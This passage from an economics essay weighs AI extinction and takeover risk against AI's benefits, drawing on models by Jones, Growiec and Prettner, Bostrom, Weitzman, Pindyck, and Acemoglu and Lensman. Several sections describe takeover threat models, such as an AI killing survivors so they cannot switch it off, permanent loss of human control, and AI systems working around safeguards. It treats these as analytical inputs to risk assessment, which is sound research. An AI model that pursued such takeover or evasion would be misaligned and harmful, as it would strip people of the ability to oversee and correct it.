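The 91 percent figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate is fixed. Under that assumption, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting this extra growth dominates the calculation. Jones also tried a version with a fixed number of births each year. In that version, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population only once, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

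Both versions treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower every cutoff.

### A planner who would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their scenarios depend on four uncertain steps:

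- transformative AI arrives;
- it takes over the most important decisions;
- its goals conflict with human welfare;
- if its goals are good at first, people cannot correct them when circumstances change.

Catastrophe requires the first two steps and at least one of the other two. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 19 percent. If AI takes over and everything goes well, the economy might grow by 30 percent a year. Without a takeover, growth in these calculations stays at 1.75 percent a year because slow human decisions hold it back.

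They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for 30 percent growth, at a discount rate of 3 percent. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance. At η = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure is 0.28 percent, and at η = 2 it is about 1 in 87,000.

At η = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Utility eventually grows by 9 percent a year, faster than the 3 percent discount rate, so the good future has infinite value. This upward divergence doesn't require any uncertainty about growth.

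At η = 1.5, if extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would build the technology only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger instead increased with the logarithm of consumption, the planner, still at η = 1.5, would refuse to build it at essentially any rate of increase. At η = 2, the planner would refuse even if the chance of immediate extinction were only 0.003 percent.

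These very low cutoffs depend on both η and the value of life implied by Growiec and Prettner's utility function. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For a typical American, the minimum would be about a dollar a year. At η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone with 40 years left and yearly consumption of $40,000, those remaining years are worth about $690 million, roughly 70 times the $10 million that American agencies use to value a life.

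If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, and nothing else changes, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at η = 1.5, and from 1 in 87,000 to about 8 percent at η = 2. A planner with ordinary values for life and risk aversion would still reject many of the risks that AI researchers consider plausible, but would not insist on near-perfect safety.

The people who decide may also be less cautious than this planner. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and that their careers indicate an unusually high tolerance for risk. An η of 1 or less might describe them better, and at those values the potential benefits carry much more weight.

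### Who receives the gains

All of these calculations use average consumption, but AI could make the economy much richer while making most households poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a sudden advance that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so its consumption falls by 25 percent. Shares in AI companies would pay off in that situation, but they are only a partial hedge because founders and early investors hold much of the capital privately.

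If such an advance has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these advances lead to extinction, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0. An investor can hedge against losing out in a rich world but, as Weitzman observed, not against its collapse.

AI agents generated most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its propositions is incorrect as written unless extinction risk is left out. Under that proposition, households might block AI even when the likely gains exceed the losses. Leaving extinction out, suppose a household has a 70 percent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 percent chance of losing a quarter of it, as in Chen's example. With risk aversion of η = 2, it should take the gamble, and it should refuse only if η is above about 5. Unequal gains therefore weaken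 the case for AI's upside, but in this example they don't overturn it at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

### Delay and the people alive now

Comparing building AI now with never building it overstates the loss from caution, because delay only postpones AI's benefits, whereas extinction removes them permanently. In Jones's second model, at η = 2 and with 10 percent growth, waiting ten years is as bad as a 1.6 percent risk of extinction, or a 5.8 percent risk if AI also halves mortality. A ten-year delay that eliminated a 10 percent risk would therefore be worthwhile in both cases, even though with halved mortality the same risk would be far too small to justify giving up AI forever.

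Very fast growth can even make the loss from a delay look small. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. That would leave one-eighth of consumption, a gap that an economy growing by 30 percent a year makes up in about seven years.

The counter-reply is that people who die during the delay lose the benefits permanently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over ten years. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would not be safe without it either.

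His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent.

This cutoff depends heavily on how many years of life AI adds and how much people value them. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years at 3 percent, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, it would be about 44 percent even with the 1,400-year lifespan. In his fuller models, which allow safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

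Those models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent risk of death each year, which implies that about 22 percent of people would die within ten years. But the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year, or roughly 8 percent over ten years. The share is lower because most people are young enough that their risk of death lies mainly in later decades. If a ten-year delay would eliminate the extinction risk, and people alive today do not discount the future, Bostrom's constant rate implies that the delay is worthwhile for them if the extinction risk is above about 21 percent. With actual death rates, the threshold is closer to 8 percent.

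People's views on delay would also depend on their age and health. Someone with a life expectancy of ten years has a good chance of dying before a ten-year delay ends, while a healthy 20-year-old would almost certainly survive it. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want AI early.

The larger disagreement is over whether to count people who do not exist yet. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and he cites his own earlier work showing that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has little relevance to policy. The reply was that the interests of people alive today might still be one part of a more complete view. *A simple model of AGI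 deployment risk* describes a similar conflict, in which a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one.

The deaths during a delay matter, and an analysis that counts only the risk of extinction leaves them out. But people alive today also care about their children and about what happens after they die. The more they care about these things, the less an early launch can offer them in return for the risk.

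## Whether AI harm is continuous or all-or-nothing, and whether tail shape matters

Weitzman's theorem applies only to harms whose size is unknown and has no clear limit. Much of the concern about AI involves a harm that either kills everyone or does not happen. In that case only the probability is unknown, and uncertainty about a probability behaves very differently from uncertainty about a size.

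### Unknown odds and unknown size

Weitzman treats death as a yes-or-no event with a utility of zero, which makes expected utility linear in its probability, q. So when experts disagree about the chance of extinction, as in the survey of AI researchers, only the average of their estimates affects expected utility.

Suppose, for example, that a single multiplier, m, represents an analyst's uncertainty about AI and averages 1. In the first case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent times m. In the second, a catastrophe has exactly a 1 percent chance of happening and lowers log consumption by 3 times m, which leaves people with 5 percent of today's consumption if m is 1. The table gives the results with η at 2, no impatience and no floor on consumption.

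| Equally likely values of m | Unknown odds: average chance of extinction | Unknown size: price of a sure future unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 1% | 42 |
| 0.1 or 1.9 | 1% | 448 |

The same uncertainty multiplies the price by 90 in one case and changes nothing in the other.

The analyst has to average the probabilities before working out what society would pay to remove the risk. If the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, the average is 1 percent. With λ at 100, society would give up 50 percent of a year's consumption to remove that 1 percent risk. Calculating the payment separately for each probability gives 9 percent and 66 percent, and the average of those payments, 37 percent, is too low.

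A probability also cannot exceed 1, whereas Weitzman's prior gives weight to arbitrarily large spreads. Ignorance still matters, but only through the average probability, so the choice of prior can change the estimate, but not without limit. A forecaster who starts by treating every yearly probability of catastrophe as equally likely, and then sees ten years without one, should put the chance for the next year at 1 in 12. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, makes it 1 in 22.

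Over many years, uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction even raises the chance of survival. If the risk is 1 percent every year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, and stays the same every year, the chance is 53 percent, because the lower risk accounts for most of the futures in which people survive.

An all-or-nothing risk can still be large. If we treat extinction in Weitzman's formula as a fall in consumption to a floor, a 1 percent chance of extinction puts the price of a sure unit of consumption at about 100 with a floor of 0.01 and about 10,000 with a floor of 0.001. The price grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, even though no part of the distribution follows a power law. But this price is the wrong measure for extinction, since nobody would be left to consume the extra unit.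 The expected loss is qλ, so a small probability q can dominate the calculation if the loss λ is large enough. The dismal theorem adds nothing to an argument about the sizes of q and λ.

### The record of past disasters

The case for continuous harm starts from wars, epidemics and cyberattacks, through which AI might also do damage. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) fits a power law to battle deaths in wars from 1823 to 2003. The tail exponent is about 0.53, so wars with ten times as many deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer. *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) puts the exponent for deaths in major epidemics below 1, and *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimates an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities stolen in a data breach.

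Such fits are open to dispute. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, found that a lognormal distribution describes the size of data breaches. That is still a fat tail by Weitzman's definition, but it thins out faster than any power law. A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths from wars or epidemics because the population is finite. The power law must therefore stop holding above some size, but the data contain no event large enough to show where.

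Extrapolating these curves to extinction gives implausible results. Taken literally, Clauset's exponent implies that about 3 in 10 wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. But killing the last survivors on remote islands is a different task from killing soldiers, and a curve fitted to past wars contains no information about how often a war would do that.

If AI mainly makes wars, epidemics and cyberattacks more frequent, its harms should come in many sizes, as the harms from those events do. Carpenter and colleagues assume this in their model, where losses are separate events of random size that add up over time. The model does not allow for an event after which no others can happen.

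Perrier's threshold model concentrates some probability at zero loss, but beyond the threshold the loss can be any size. All-or-nothing harm also requires some probability to be concentrated at extinction.

### Would an AI catastrophe stop halfway?

The argument for that second lump is that a system able to defeat humanity would have a reason to kill any survivors, since they could still try to switch it off. It might also kill them unintentionally, by using up resources that people need or by cooling the planet to suit its machines. Forecasters made these arguments in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised. Some added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

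Other forecasters doubted that any AI system would kill everyone. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. It might look for resources in space instead. People would also defend themselves.

These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but most of them do not make the harm continuous. If an AI took over and left the survivors alone because they no longer posed a threat, the lump would move from extinction to something just short of it. The death toll would still jump from a few people to nearly everyone. Another argument from the tournament is that several AI systems might fight each other over resources, with people as collateral damage. This fits continuous harm better because such a war could end at almost any point.

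AI risk is probably a mixture of continuous and all-or-nothing harm. Misuse and accidents would cause harm of many sizes, while the possibility of a takeover would add a concentration of probability near the most extreme losses.

### Losing control without dying out

A permanent loss of control that leaves people alive lies between these cases. Andrew Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, includes a formula that helps to place it. Society's welfare is

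W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · U(c_t) · S_t dt

where c_t is consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers c_t for a while. Extinction switches S_t to 0 for good. Leigh adds that a catastrophe could belong with extinction if it permanently ruled out recovery.

If an AI takes control and keeps people alive, S_t stays at 1 and c_t moves to a new level that people can no longer change. Such a takeover either happens or doesn't, but how bad it would be is a matter of degree, and nobody knows whether people would live comfortably or miserably.

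Uncertainty about that level matters in the way Weitzman described. Suppose η is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Jones's figure for the average American. Utility at a share c of today's consumption is then 7 − 1/c. A permanent fall to half of today's consumption lowers utility by 1 unit a year, a sixth of the loss from extinction. If consumption were equally likely to settle at 20 or 80 percent of today's level, its average would still be half, but the expected loss would more than double.

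Under the formula, life at less than about 14 percent of today's consumption is worse than death, so λ no longer caps the loss. We should not take that threshold literally, since billions of people live on less than 14 percent of what Americans consume and do not consider their lives worthless. But a lasting state worse than death is possible in principle, and consumption is a poor measure of what people lose when they can no longer govern themselves. An analyst who uses the value of life as a cap therefore needs a separate estimate for this outcome, which is the part of AI risk where a loss with no upper limit is most plausible.

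### What paired forecasts imply

One way to test for a lump is to compare forecasts of a lesser catastrophe with forecasts of extinction. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and experts in each field.

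Extinction takes about ten times as many deaths as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. If deaths follow a power law, the tail exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the probability of catastrophe to the probability of extinction. The table gives this exponent for the median AI forecasts that Hadshar reports.

| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes that end in extinction | Implied exponent |
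|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 1 in 24 | 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 5.6 | 0.75 |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 1 in 18 | 1.2 |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 1 in 4.5 | 0.66 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 | 0.60 |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, but they nearly agree on how likely a catastrophe would be to lead to extinction.

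An exponent of 0.6 or 0.75 is weak evidence for a power law, even though it is similar to the figures for wars and data breaches, because a distribution with a lump of probability at extinction fits the same numbers exactly. For example, the superforecasters' 2.13 percent could consist of a 1.75 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills between a tenth and half of humanity, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, and nothing in between. A power law also has a lump at extinction, because deaths cannot exceed the population, so all the probability that the curve gives to more than eight billion deaths has to fall there.

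The two shapes differ only in the middle. The superforecasters' chance that AI kills at least half of humanity by 2100 would be 0.64 percent on the power law and 0.38 percent on the lump just described. A question about half of humanity could therefore help to tell the shapes apart, but the answers to a question about nine-tenths would be too close, at 0.41 and 0.38 percent.

The exponent also depends on what we measure. If we count survivors instead of deaths, the same 2100 forecasts imply that the probability that less than a given share of people survives falls in proportion to that share raised to the power 0.12. Nordhaus's condition for a finite price compares η with this kind of exponent, but for consumption. If consumption per person fell in proportion to the number of survivors, the exponent would be 0.12, far below an η of 2, and the tail would dominate. But the forecasts don't cover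 how much each survivor would consume, so we can't use them to determine whether the condition holds.

Superforecasters thought AI catastrophes were more likely to end in extinction than other kinds, at 1 in 5.6. For nuclear catastrophes by 2100, they put the figure at about 1 in 54. Their answers imply 1 in 12 for natural dangers other than disease, and about 1 in 150 for pathogens, which the institute covered in a separate survey after the tournament.

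Superforecasters also did not seem to expect AI harm to follow one fixed power law, which would have the same exponent for 2030 as for 2100. They expected the few catastrophes of the near future to be partial and later ones to be much more complete. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Both answers suggest that they had in mind a separate route to extinction that would require much more capable systems.

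Other pairs that Hadshar collects look even more like a lump:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 3.99 percent and the chance of extinction was 1.9 percent, so almost half of the catastrophes would be total.
- The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave about 14 percent by 2070 to AI systems seeking power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and 5 percent to an existential catastrophe, which in his definition includes permanent disempowerment.
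- A survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom produced 5 percent both for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for its killing everyone. That implies an exponent of zero, or pure all-or-nothing harm.

These ratios are rough because each tournament figure is a median for one question, and the ratio of two medians may not match what any forecaster believed. They also depend on which forecasters are included. Forecasts from the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers imply that only about 1 in 21 AI catastrophes by 2100 would end in extinction, which raises the exponent from 0.75 to 1.3. The forecasts closed in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Neither of the tournament's questions counts a takeover that kills nobody, so the pairs don't cover loss of control without extinction.

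Later results do not favor either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

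For policy, the disagreement about the level of risk is larger than the disagreement about the shape of the tail. Under a power law, the superforecasters' estimates imply that catastrophes will kill 0.88 percent of humanity on average by 2100. The figure falls to 0.56 percent if extinction is treated as a separate, all-or-nothing outcome and every lesser catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. The choice of shape therefore changes expected deaths by a factor of 1.6, while superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of eight on the chance of extinction.

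### Thin tails can justify as much action

Pindyck made a more general argument against focusing on the shape of the tail. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, a fat-tailed power law and a thin-tailed exponential, and set both to give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. But the power law gives a 4.1 percent chance of more than 10°C, compared with 0.67 percent for the exponential. In his model, T degrees of warming leave 1/(1 + T) of consumption, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it.

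With η at 2 and no limit on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the power law. Pindyck then assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The next table uses his formulas to show how the comparison changes with that temperature. The last column uses an exponential with a mean of 3°C instead of 2°C, to match the mean of the power law.

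| Marginal utility stops rising at | Power law | Exponential, mean 2°C | Exponential, mean 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7.9 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 10°C | 12.8 | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| 20°C | 20.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |

With a low cap, even the milder thin-tailed distribution, an exponential, makes protection more valuable than the fat-tailed one does, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. When the thin and fat tails have the same mean, protection is worth more under the thin tail until the cap reaches about 26°C, where less than 4 percent of consumption is left. Pindyck also let marginal utility triple at the cap to account for lost lives. Protection then becomes worth more under the fat tail than under the milder exponential at a cap of 6°C, instead of just below 10°C.

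Pindyck concluded that the case for insurance against a climate catastrophe needs only a significant probability, a large loss and a way to reduce one of them. He thought that if people generally agree that warming of more than 10°C would be catastrophic, and it is not too improbable, governments should act without waiting for economists to agree on a utility function.

He conceded that a fat tail calls for a much stronger response if only extreme outcomes matter. *A tale of tails* (2011), which built thin, intermediate and fat tails into a climate-economy model, also treats the tail's shape as important for the social cost of carbon. The table supports both views, since the choice of tail matters little with a low cap and a good deal with a high one.

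The concession does not cover all-or-nothing harm from AI, even though extreme outcomes are the main worry there. A fat tail can justify more action against such harm only by making extinction more probable, and analysts who have estimated that probability directly do not also need to consider the tail.

### Several catastrophes at once

A large willingness to pay to avoid one catastrophe is not enough to justify the spending if society faces others as well. Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Society could not pay that much for all twelve, because the total would be 120 percent of GDP.

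In the simplest example in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), two future catastrophes will each halve consumption unless society prevents them. With η at 2 and no discounting, society would give up 33 percent of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat. If the other were still to come, society would give up 40 percent, because people would expect to be poorer and so would value the consumption saved more. It would give up 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the 80 percent from adding the amounts for each.

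Now suppose that preventing each one costs 35 percent of consumption. Preventing either one alone would pass a cost-benefit test. After paying to prevent the first, however, society would be willing to give up only 33 percent of what it has left to prevent the second, which is less than the cost. It should therefore prevent one and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

The general rule uses two quantities for each catastrophe. If society would pay a share w of consumption to prevent it, and prevention costs a share τ, then

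B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes for which 1 plus the sum of the Bs, divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, is largest. Martin and Pindyck summarise this as benefits adding while costs multiply. After society decides to prevent a first catastrophe, a second is worth preventing only if

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

In one of their examples, society would pay 60 percent to prevent the first catastrophe and 20 percent to prevent the second, and preventing the second costs 10 percent. With η at 3, the ratio for the second is about 2.4, below the hurdle of 6.25. If the first were an AI catastrophe and the second an engineered pandemic, society should not act to prevent the pandemic, even though doing so would be worth twice its cost if the pandemic were the only threat.

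Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes where preventing the first has by far the largest benefit, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two. Small dangers also interact if there are enough of them. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent 17 of them at η = 2 and only six at η = 4, however many more it faces.

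How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the safety budget. Spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, like the $100 billion that Jones called easy to justify, would barely affect what society can afford to spend on pandemics, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP would affect it significantly.

Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that make people poorer. The expectation of being poorer is the usual reason for paying more to prevent one catastrophe when others threaten, but it does not apply to all-or-nothing harm such as extinction. If AI and pandemics each have an independent 20 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving both. Removing one risk raises that chance by 16 percentage points, and removing the other then raises it by 20. The second removal is more valuable because people saved from one extinction benefit only if they also escape the other.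 This extra benefit is negligible when the risks are 1 percent each, and both removals must still be paid for from the same budget.

### Two AI risks with the same expected loss

Suppose the number of people killed each year in accidents with AI systems follows an exponential distribution with an average of 80,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that AI kills all eight billion people, which also amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year.

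If society counts only people now alive and values every life equally, it should pay the same to cut either risk by a tenth. If it also cares about future generations, it should pay more to cut the risk of extinction.

The best safeguards differ even when the budgets are equal. A measure that keeps deaths in any year below one million, perhaps by limiting how many systems can fail together, would on average save nearly all of the 80,000 lives a year from the extinction risk, but less than one a year from the accidents, because they almost never kill that many. Halving the deaths in ordinary accidents would save 40,000 lives a year but would not reduce deaths from the extinction risk.

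Regulators would also need different evidence for the two kinds of risk. Ten years of accident records would let them estimate average deaths to within about 30 percent, which is enough to notice a safeguard that cut deaths sharply. With the extinction risk, there would be a 99.99 percent chance of no deaths in ten years, whether or not the safeguard worked. Regulators would have to judge that safeguard by testing whether it withstands AI systems' attempts to get around it.

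## Acting early or waiting to learn

It takes time to test a safeguard or find out how dangerous a technology is. A government that waits for the results gives up some benefits, but if it goes ahead, it may be unable to reverse the decision. Economists first studied this choice for irreversible decisions about nature, such as clearing a forest or flooding a valley.

### The value of keeping a choice open

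The idea goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, so unlike Weitzman's theorem, it does not depend on risk aversion.

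Suppose a road is worth 10, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who has to decide now builds the road. If the planner can first learn what the forest is worth, they build only if it is worth 0, and the average outcome rises to 14. The gain of 4 is the option value, and waiting is better unless the delay loses more than that.

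The option value exists because building is permanent. The planner can preserve the forest this year and still build next year, but cannot restore an old forest after building. If trees grew back overnight, the planner could build at once and correct any mistake later.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive, because the losses from delay may be larger. The gain also depends on learning something in the meantime. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

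The result is also less general than the forest example suggests, because many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Under CRRA, that unwillingness rises with η, so the case is most likely to fail at the high values of η that make catastrophes look worst.

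### Irreversibility on both sides

Climate policy lacks the forest's simple asymmetry. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, listed both global warming and sunk investments among irreversible changes with uncertain costs and benefits. Weitzman described climate policy as caught on "the four horns of two dilemmas":

- Accumulated greenhouse gases may prove a hugely expensive mistake that nobody can reverse, but so may massive investments in clean technology that turn out to be partly unnecessary.
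- Climate catastrophes develop slowly enough to allow some learning and correction, but the climate responds to emissions with lags of up to several centuries.

The lags can change the decision. Suppose replacing a country's coal plants costs 10 and would prevent damage of 4 if warming is mild or 20 if it is severe, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 2 on average. Waiting to learn how severe warming will be would be worth 5 if the country could still prevent all of the damage, because it would then invest only in the severe case. But every tenth of the severe damage that becomes unavoidable during the wait reduces the value of waiting by 1. If waiting makes more than 30 percent of that damage unavoidable, the country should invest now.

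Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) interpreted the precautionary principle to mean that expected scientific progress is not a reason to postpone prevention, and they investigated when that rule is optimal. Weitzman also raised the possibility that past emissions have already fattened the tail so much that near-term cuts make little difference.

With AI, too, both release and delay have irreversible consequences. A developer cannot recall a model that others have copied, and people who die during a delay never receive the benefits.

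### Learning about a fat tail

Weitzman acknowledged that his two-period model leaves out the value of waiting and learning. The worked example from the discussion of the theorem gives some idea of how much learning could matter. With three observations and a floor of 0.001, the price of a sure unit of future consumption was 107. If a fourth observation shows consumption unchanged, the price falls to about 9, because an ordinary outcome makes a very large spread less likely.

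About 94 percent of possible fourth observations would lower the price. The other 6 percent, in which consumption falls by more than 57 percent or rises to more than 2.3 times its starting level, would raise it. Some would raise it so much that the average over all possible observations is still 107. The fourth observation will therefore probably lower the price, but a forecaster cannot use a lower price before seeing it.

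The chance to learn can justify a smaller effort at first. Suppose a protective measure is worth buying only if the price is above 50. Society should buy it today if the choice is now or never. But if society can buy the same protection after the next observation, it will probably find that it doesn't need to. Waiting saves nothing if protection takes so long to work that society has to start before the observation arrives. The saving is also less certain for AI, because evidence about old models becomes less useful as developers replace them.

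### A worked example for AI

Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 years of consumption, while extinction would cost 200 years of consumption. A 5 percent risk of extinction would cancel the benefits. This is close to the 4.9 percent in Jones's second model for 10 percent growth at η = 2. The system's risk is either 10 percent or 1 percent, and the developer thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that it is 10 percent.

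The average risk is 2.8 percent, so the expected loss is 5.6 and deploying now is worth 4.4. A developer who knew the risk was low would deploy and gain 8. One who knew it was high would not deploy, because deploying would lose 10 on average.

Now suppose a year's delay has a 50 percent chance of revealing which risk is the true one. The developer then has a 10 percent chance of discovering a high risk and avoiding the loss of 10 years of consumption, so the information is worth 1 year of consumption. In the other 90 percent of cases, the developer deploys a year late and loses a year of benefits. Waiting is therefore worse than deploying immediately if that year of benefits is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1, years of consumption, which is 11 percent of the system's benefits.

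| Chance that a year's delay reveals the risk | Highest delay cost worth paying (years of consumption) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 |

In Jones's model, a one-year delay loses about 4 percent of AI's benefits, or 0.4 years of consumption in this example. Waiting is then worthwhile if it has at least a 19 percent chance of revealing the risk.

If AI also halves mortality, his model puts the benefits at 58 years of consumption in this example, or 29 percent of the loss from extinction. The developer should then deploy even if the risk is 10 percent. Nothing learned during the year could change that decision, so learning is no reason to wait. A delay could still be worthwhile if it made the system safer.

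The answer also changes if the risk can be discovered only by using the system. Waiting then provides no information, so it is not worthwhile if delay causes any loss. Suppose the benefits and the risk are spread evenly over ten years of use, and the developer can withdraw the system at any time. If the first year of use has a 50 percent chance of revealing the risk, deploying is worth 5.3 instead of 4.4, because the developer can stop after discovering a high risk.

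The chance to learn from use can justify starting even for a pessimistic developer. If the two risks are equally likely, the expected loss from ten years of use is 11, and a developer who could never learn more should refuse to deploy. A trial year has an expected loss of only 0.1 and a 1 in 4 chance of showing that the risk is low, in which case the remaining nine years are worth 7.2. Starting is therefore worth 1.7 on average, provided the developer withdraws the system unless the trial shows that the risk is low.

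The developer gets this gain only if it can withdraw the system. Otherwise, a warning after deployment is useless, and deploying is again worth 4.4 to the optimist and −1 to the pessimist.

### Why two models of AI adoption disagree

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch sector by sector from an old technology to a faster-growing one. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back, so they keep suffering damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as a possible example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if they turn out to harm learning.

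Society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw exists. If it does, the disaster has about a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate that the flaw exists, to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it would do the least damage, and to extend it to others as confidence grows.

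In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and a disaster causes damage worth one to five times the affected sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should sometimes spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters less by comparison. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. When damage is small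 relative to output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The long initial wait partly reflects another assumption, that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices no benefits at first. If it started out 50 percent better and grew by 2.6 percent a year, about 12 percent of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula. Full adoption would still take about 29 years.

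Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reached a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning comes with time, at a speed that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who adopt AI in the first period.

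The table shows his results for how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where society cannot learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI in that world, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

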